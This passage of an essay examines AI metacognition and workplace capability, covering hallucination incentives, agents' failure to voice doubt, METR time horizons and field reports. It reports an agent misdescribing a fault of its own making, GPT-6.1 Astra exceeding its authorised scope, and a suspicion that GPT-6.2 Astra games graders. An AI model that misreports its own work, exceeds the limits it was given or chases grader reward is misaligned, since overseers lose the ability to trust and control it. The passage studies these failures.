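With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Answering has a positive expected score only above 75%. A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula yields 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adapt to it. The right threshold depends on the work. If sending a travel claim down the wrong route costs a firm three times what a correct decision saves, the assistant should ask a person whenever it is less than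 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth might still score "I don't know" below a mostly sound answer with an invented detail. The researchers argue that adding a few honesty tests won't help much while the main rankings reward guessing. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

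The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what the incentive is, not how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks and how much from other causes, such as users who prefer a confident tone. A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right.

Researchers usually test this through calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In a talk, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, said that training after pretraining damages calibration by treating "I don't know" as no better than a mistake. But even a well-calibrated model may be unable to tell which of its answers are right. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each wrong answer loses 3 points. One model reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it should abstain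 on every question and score zero. The other identifies which 60 of its answers are right, gives only those and scores 60. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work that concluded that models' confidence judgments are still far from effective at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge is mixed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when those models were more capable. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outside observers lack. But the review also cites behavioural games in which models showed only limited, context-dependent metacognition.

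### Conflicts that never reach the final answer

Daphne noticed a problem, acted on it and changed her plan. Tests with single questions miss much of this. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) looked for all three behaviors in agents, which are models connected to tools such as web search. The study tested five combinations of model and software, with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. These were not the strongest models available when the study appeared in October 2026.

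In one experiment, researchers found out what a model believed about a factual question, then gave it two passages with contradictory answers. The GPT-5 agent's accuracy was 3.2%, compared with 58.4% when both passages gave the correct answer. All four agents tested lost more than 30 percentage points. Poor judgement may not fully explain the GPT-5 agent's fall. If one of the two contradictory passages was right, picking one at random would have given far better accuracy than 3%, so the choice of questions or the scoring may have contributed.

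The other experiment used research tasks with many steps, on questions where the model started out with a confident but false belief. A judge model read the record of each attempt, and the researchers scored three behaviours:

- whether the agent noticed a conflict in the evidence along the way
- whether it then made a new tool call and finished properly
- whether it told the user that it was unsure, in the cases where its final answer was wrong.

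The agents often noticed conflicts but didn't express doubt in their answers. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, the Claude agent scored 90% for recognising conflicts, on a measure that also penalises false alarms, yet it often gave wrong answers without mentioning any doubt. Across all the agents and tasks, the most accurate pairings of agent and task were the least likely to admit uncertainty when wrong. The fitted rate of admitting uncertainty in wrong answers fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy.

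Parts of that trend rest on small samples. The Claude agent scored 81.8% on GAIA, another set of tasks, with a wide margin of error. Both figures are consistent with nine right answers out of eleven, which would leave only two wrong answers in which the agent could have admitted doubt. Human annotators who checked samples agreed with one another on only 76% of the judgments about whether an agent had noticed a conflict, and on 85% of those about whether it had admitted doubt.

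Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On the MoNaCo benchmark, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. A leaderboard would show only the seven-point loss in accuracy. But if one treats every MoNaCo answer as simply right or wrong, the share of all answers that were wrong and gave no warning fell from about 69% to about 30%. Most people who rely on an assistant would accept the lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors without warning.

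This score may overstate the improvement because it covers only wrong answers. An agent that ended every reply with "but I may be mistaken" would get 100%. To count as a Daphne, it would also have to stay confident when it was right. Still, a single instruction produced most of the change, so these models could express doubt but mostly didn't by default. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, and it counts against the idea that the architecture prevents models from admitting ignorance.

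### Whether wisdom needs values or a life

All of these tests have an answer key, but a penalty for wrong answers is no use in a case like the siblings' fight over an inheritance, where nobody can say which answer is wrong. Many people would also say that settling such a dispute takes concern for the family as well as good metacognition, and the common wisdom model supports that view.

Johnson and colleagues accept that most theories of wisdom include concern for others, but they propose giving machines the right strategies instead of the "right" values, since people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which a machine avoids any action that could be harmful under any one of several conflicting norms. But somebody has to choose those norms, so the strategy still depends on a judgement about values. Strategies can also serve bad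 ends, as when a con artist uses skill at taking another person's perspective to deceive them.

They reply that people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. They also suggest that concern for others often benefits even a selfish person, because people deal with each other repeatedly and have reputations to protect. That may be true of people, who also feel shame and guilt, but the article acknowledges in its discussion of cooperation that a machine may feel neither. It also leaves open whether someone could use a wise machine for malicious ends.

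The two components of wisdom matter differently for human-level AI. Con artists have human-level intelligence, so a machine could match people at cognitive tasks without moral aspirations, though that would be dangerous. A machine seems much less likely to match Daphne at her job without knowing when to ask for help.

Another objection is that wisdom has to come from lived experience. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* reports that some psychological theories hold that people become wise only through difficult experiences. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a related argument about machines: an agent without lasting memory can't preserve regret or learn why its earlier reasoning failed. This applies to an assistant that starts afresh with every conversation, but much less to one that keeps a record of its mistakes. Regret gives people a motive to review their mistakes, but it is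 unclear whether it would add anything for a machine that already keeps a good record.

The evidence from people only partly supports the objection. In the study by Glück and colleagues, Berlin scores did not correlate significantly with age, and the top quarter of participants were no older than the rest. So years alone don't bring wisdom, though particular hardships still might. Having something at stake can make judgement worse, since people reason more wisely about other people's problems. An adviser with nothing to lose, such as a machine, is always reasoning about someone else's problems. The objection is stronger as a claim about how wisdom develops. A person who once ruined a friendship over money may have learned something she couldn't have got from a book, and nobody has shown whether reading a million such stories is an adequate substitute for that experience.

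### Telling wise actions from wise words

Johnson and colleagues suggest testing machines on new, detailed versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use for people, with human raters scoring the reasoning. They would let other models do the rating if the models' scores agreed with those of the human raters. They would also add dilemmas that AI agents might face themselves, such as whether to carry out a morally doubtful request.

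A language model could do very well on such a test by imitation, because its training data includes a great deal of advice, as well as research articles that explain what the raters look for. Changing the details of a dilemma prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but "it depends on her circumstances, and I can't be certain" fits almost any dilemma. Asking for the reasoning doesn't solve this either, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, as Johnson and colleagues point out. People's answers have the same weakness, as Glück's slammed doors show, although a person who talks wisely has had to live by at least some of what they say.

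A model can even help people to be humble. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which a language model leads people to reflect on how reliable their own beliefs are. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the same model would report its own uncertainty at the end of a long search.

Johnson and colleagues concede that no test can replace real-world experience, so they want developers to introduce such machines slowly. They also expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term rather than act autonomously. That expectation is becoming less reassuring, because the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could already take up to 50 steps before anyone saw an answer.

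A final objection is that no special effort is necessary, because metacognition will improve with ordinary training as other abilities have. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) concerns models trained to predict their own accuracy, and its title suggests that fairly standard methods can teach at least some self-monitoring. Johnson and colleagues can accept this, since several of their proposals only change what training rewards. They disagree with the optimists over whether a model that learns to judge its chances on questions with known answers will also manage well in situations without them.

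An experiment could help to settle this if it scored what agents do instead of what they say. In a simulated hospital, an agent could play Daphne in several hundred cases, with the option of consulting a colleague, though each consultation would take time. The researchers would secretly vary whether the colleague knows more than the agent, and sometimes make his advice bad. They would score the agent only on how the patients fare. A wise agent would consult and defer when it helps, while one that has merely learned to sound humble would do so too often or in the wrong cases.

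Several versions of the same model could take the test after practicing on other kinds of work. If the version with ordinary training did as well as those with special training or an added monitoring module, the case for a new approach would be weak. If only a version that remembered its earlier failures did well, that would support the view that wisdom needs experience. If every version gave excellent answers to written dilemmas but then mismanaged the patients, written tests would be measuring imitation. The researchers could also include cases where the agent can raise its score by secretly harming a patient. An agent that handled everything else wisely but still took that option would show that good metacognition doesn't ensure good values.

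## What use in the real world shows

Nobody has run that hospital experiment, but companies already give agents real work, and some of them publish the results. These reports can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, because test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, while office work involves half-explained requests, goals that change midway and colleagues who know things they never wrote down.

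Field reports rarely show why a system failed, though. Suppose the travel-claims assistant sends a hotel's foreign invoice down the domestic route. It may be unable to apply the rule for foreign invoices, it may be unreliable and apply the rule correctly only nine times out of ten, or it may lack local knowledge, such as the fact that this hotel chain sends its bills from abroad. The firm could find out by running the same claim ten times, then ten more times with that fact added to the input. Hardly any field report includes such reruns.

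Field reports also tend to lack a control group, companies often write them about their own products, and human help is easy to overlook. METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, ran into all three problems. METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right if most of the extra work went into tasks that hadn't been limiting progress, but the polls are a poor measure of how fast the company is progressing.

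Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed without its own models, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its best guess was about 80%. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Human researchers remained in control throughout, and a chart of finished models doesn't show how often they stepped in.

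### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, is a compromise between a test and a field study. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. In a simple form, the curve is

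*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵏ

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't show how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Taking the first figure as exactly 16 hours gives *k* = ln 4 / ln (16/3.1) ≈ 0.84, and the curve then predicts:

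| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

The first row is an extrapolation because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A long 50% horizon may be of little use to a firm that can't check the output. Even with an 80% chance of success on each three-hour task, a model would complete a project of five such tasks without help only about a third of the time, if failures were independent.

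A 50% success rate can reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, as well as unreliability. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results look like poor reliability. Where the model always failed, it probably lacked an ability. Missing local knowledge should matter little, since METR designs its tasks to be self-contained.

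### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR can find a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, only if it has tasks that the model mostly fails. Its suite has few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Estimates for the newest models also depend more on how METR analyses the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

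Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Even if the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, the pace at which their ability improves may be changing.

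Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the measure, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small, biased sample. The problem with the human times matters less than it seems. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as typical professionals, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the trend would be the same. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, since models could improve at tidy tasks without improving at messy ones. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result.

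On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

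### The same hours inside a company

OpenAI measures something similar on work that its researchers delegate to agents. In September it reported that the agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). The success rate therefore overstates what agents can do without help. If they succeed at 60% of such tasks and need help with half of those, they can do only 30% alone.

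In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted unaided successes separately. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but METR's curve gives the older Mythos Preview an 80% chance on a task of about three hours. Success also varied enormously by type of work:

| Type of work | Unaided success |
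|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. It also relays OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise understates progress if employees now delegate harder work, but overstates it if they have learned to avoid hopeless requests.

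In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam used such data to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for vague requests and faulty tools, so his numbers depend partly on his own assumptions.

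Much of the gap may come from local knowledge. METR's times are for someone new to the project, and Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. An agent that knows nothing about a codebase is in the position of an outsider, who might need two hours for a task that takes a specialist 15 minutes. Naam's figures therefore support the claim that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in a workplace, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack an ability.

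### Work that an employer would accept

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary tasks from their own research group, such as designing graphics and planning projects, and graded the work by the standard for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They still fell short of the standard, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A follow-up by Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard.

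The individual mistakes are more informative than the average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. This looks like a failure of outcome monitoring, the check that Daphne the cardiologist makes before she acts, though one case isn't enough to tell whether Astra lacks the ability or failed to use it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's chart style but failed to learn from them and produced a cluttered chart. But Fable can now make acceptable basic charts in one try most of the time, and the group has partly automated that task.

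The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects spread over thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. This is another all-or-nothing score, so a model that met each of 20 independent criteria 84% of the time would also get about 3%. Stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Connecting an assistant to all of a firm's files may therefore not be enough to give it local knowledge.

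Some failures involve exceeding or misunderstanding what the user wanted. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression. He thinks the model may be pursuing what an automatic grader would reward, in which case better instructions alone won't fix the problem.

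### Choosing what to investigate

AI agents struggle most with research when they have to decide what is worth doing. METR's November tasks included designing a new AI evaluation that its staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. There were few such tasks, so it's hard to predict how quickly models will improve.

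Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach.

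In another METR study, AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made that training about 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1%, and had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

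Part of what looks like good research judgement may be knowledge of what a group has already tried. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the notes on every failed idea and checking whether its proposals improve. OpenAI staff mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another told the company that they were better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but were not at all sure this would last.

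### New mathematics and a disputed enzyme

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing something new. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). One concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Research problems, unlike FrontierMath's questions, have no known answers to check the work against.

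Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in the manuscript, and that the result is new and matters to mathematicians. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. It used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A company's announcement is weak evidence for such an important result, so it should remain a claim until outside specialists have checked it.

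If even a fraction of the manuscripts hold up, they show that a system trained on human writing can go beyond it. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a count of successes leaves out the failed attempts. If the model had tried 100,000 problems, 722 results would be a success rate below 1%.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and credit is harder to assign. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, the discovery could still be real and Claude's part in it useful, but the case would show what a model can do with experts' unpublished findings, not what it can discover alone. A fair test would give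 the same model the published literature without the group's findings, and give the findings to other biologists without the model.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI affects software developers' output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding increase in downloads.

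This pattern could arise even if the models had no weakness in programming. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the original, which allows 30% more releases. People would still spend as long on deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to users. The models may be unable to do that work, or firms may not let them try. The problem may also be quality, if much of the extra code was poor or unnecessary. Counts of code and releases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the missing downloads may just mean that users didn't want more software.

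### What the driving comparison proves

Waymo's 200 million miles of driving seem to show that machines need far more experience than a person learning to drive with 50 supervised hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner drives 1,500 miles, and Waymo's total is about 130,000 times that. Transformer describes the total as hundreds of human lifetimes.

But Waymo's cars drove many of those miles after they had started carrying passengers, so the total doesn't measure how much driving the software needed before it could drive. A company also has to show that its cars rarely kill anyone, while a new driver only has to pass a test. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with no deaths would still need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, however quickly its software learned.

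The learner also draws on years of earlier experience and keeps improving after the test. A fair comparison would use the number of miles the software had driven when it could first have passed the Florida test. That number might still be thousands of times the learner's 1,500, and the experiments on learning from few examples make that plausible, but the 200 million miles don't establish it. They also come from a specialised driving system, so they are little evidence of how quickly a language model can learn from its input.

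Waymo's remaining mistakes mostly look like a problem of reliability. A car that occasionally drives in circles for no apparent reason can obviously drive.

### Why computer use has been slow

Models have improved more slowly at using websites than at mathematics or programming. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says this is partly because models can't practise on real websites in parallel on a mass scale, as they can on copies of a programming project. He also mentions that pretraining includes less visual material of good quality than text, and that video fills up a model's input faster.

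If he is right, AI's computer use should improve rapidly once developers have good copies of common websites. There has been some improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether better practice sites, better vision or a generally stronger model caused the improvement.

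Patel's account still implies that something is missing, because a person can usually work out an unfamiliar booking site after a few wrong clicks, without practising on a thousand copies of it. Copies would remove the obstacle only for the sites that developers copy. A better test would be the firm's own expenses portal, which has unlabelled buttons and a form that works in only one browser. If an agent trained on copies of other sites could learn to use the portal in an afternoon, parallel practice on copies would have been enough.
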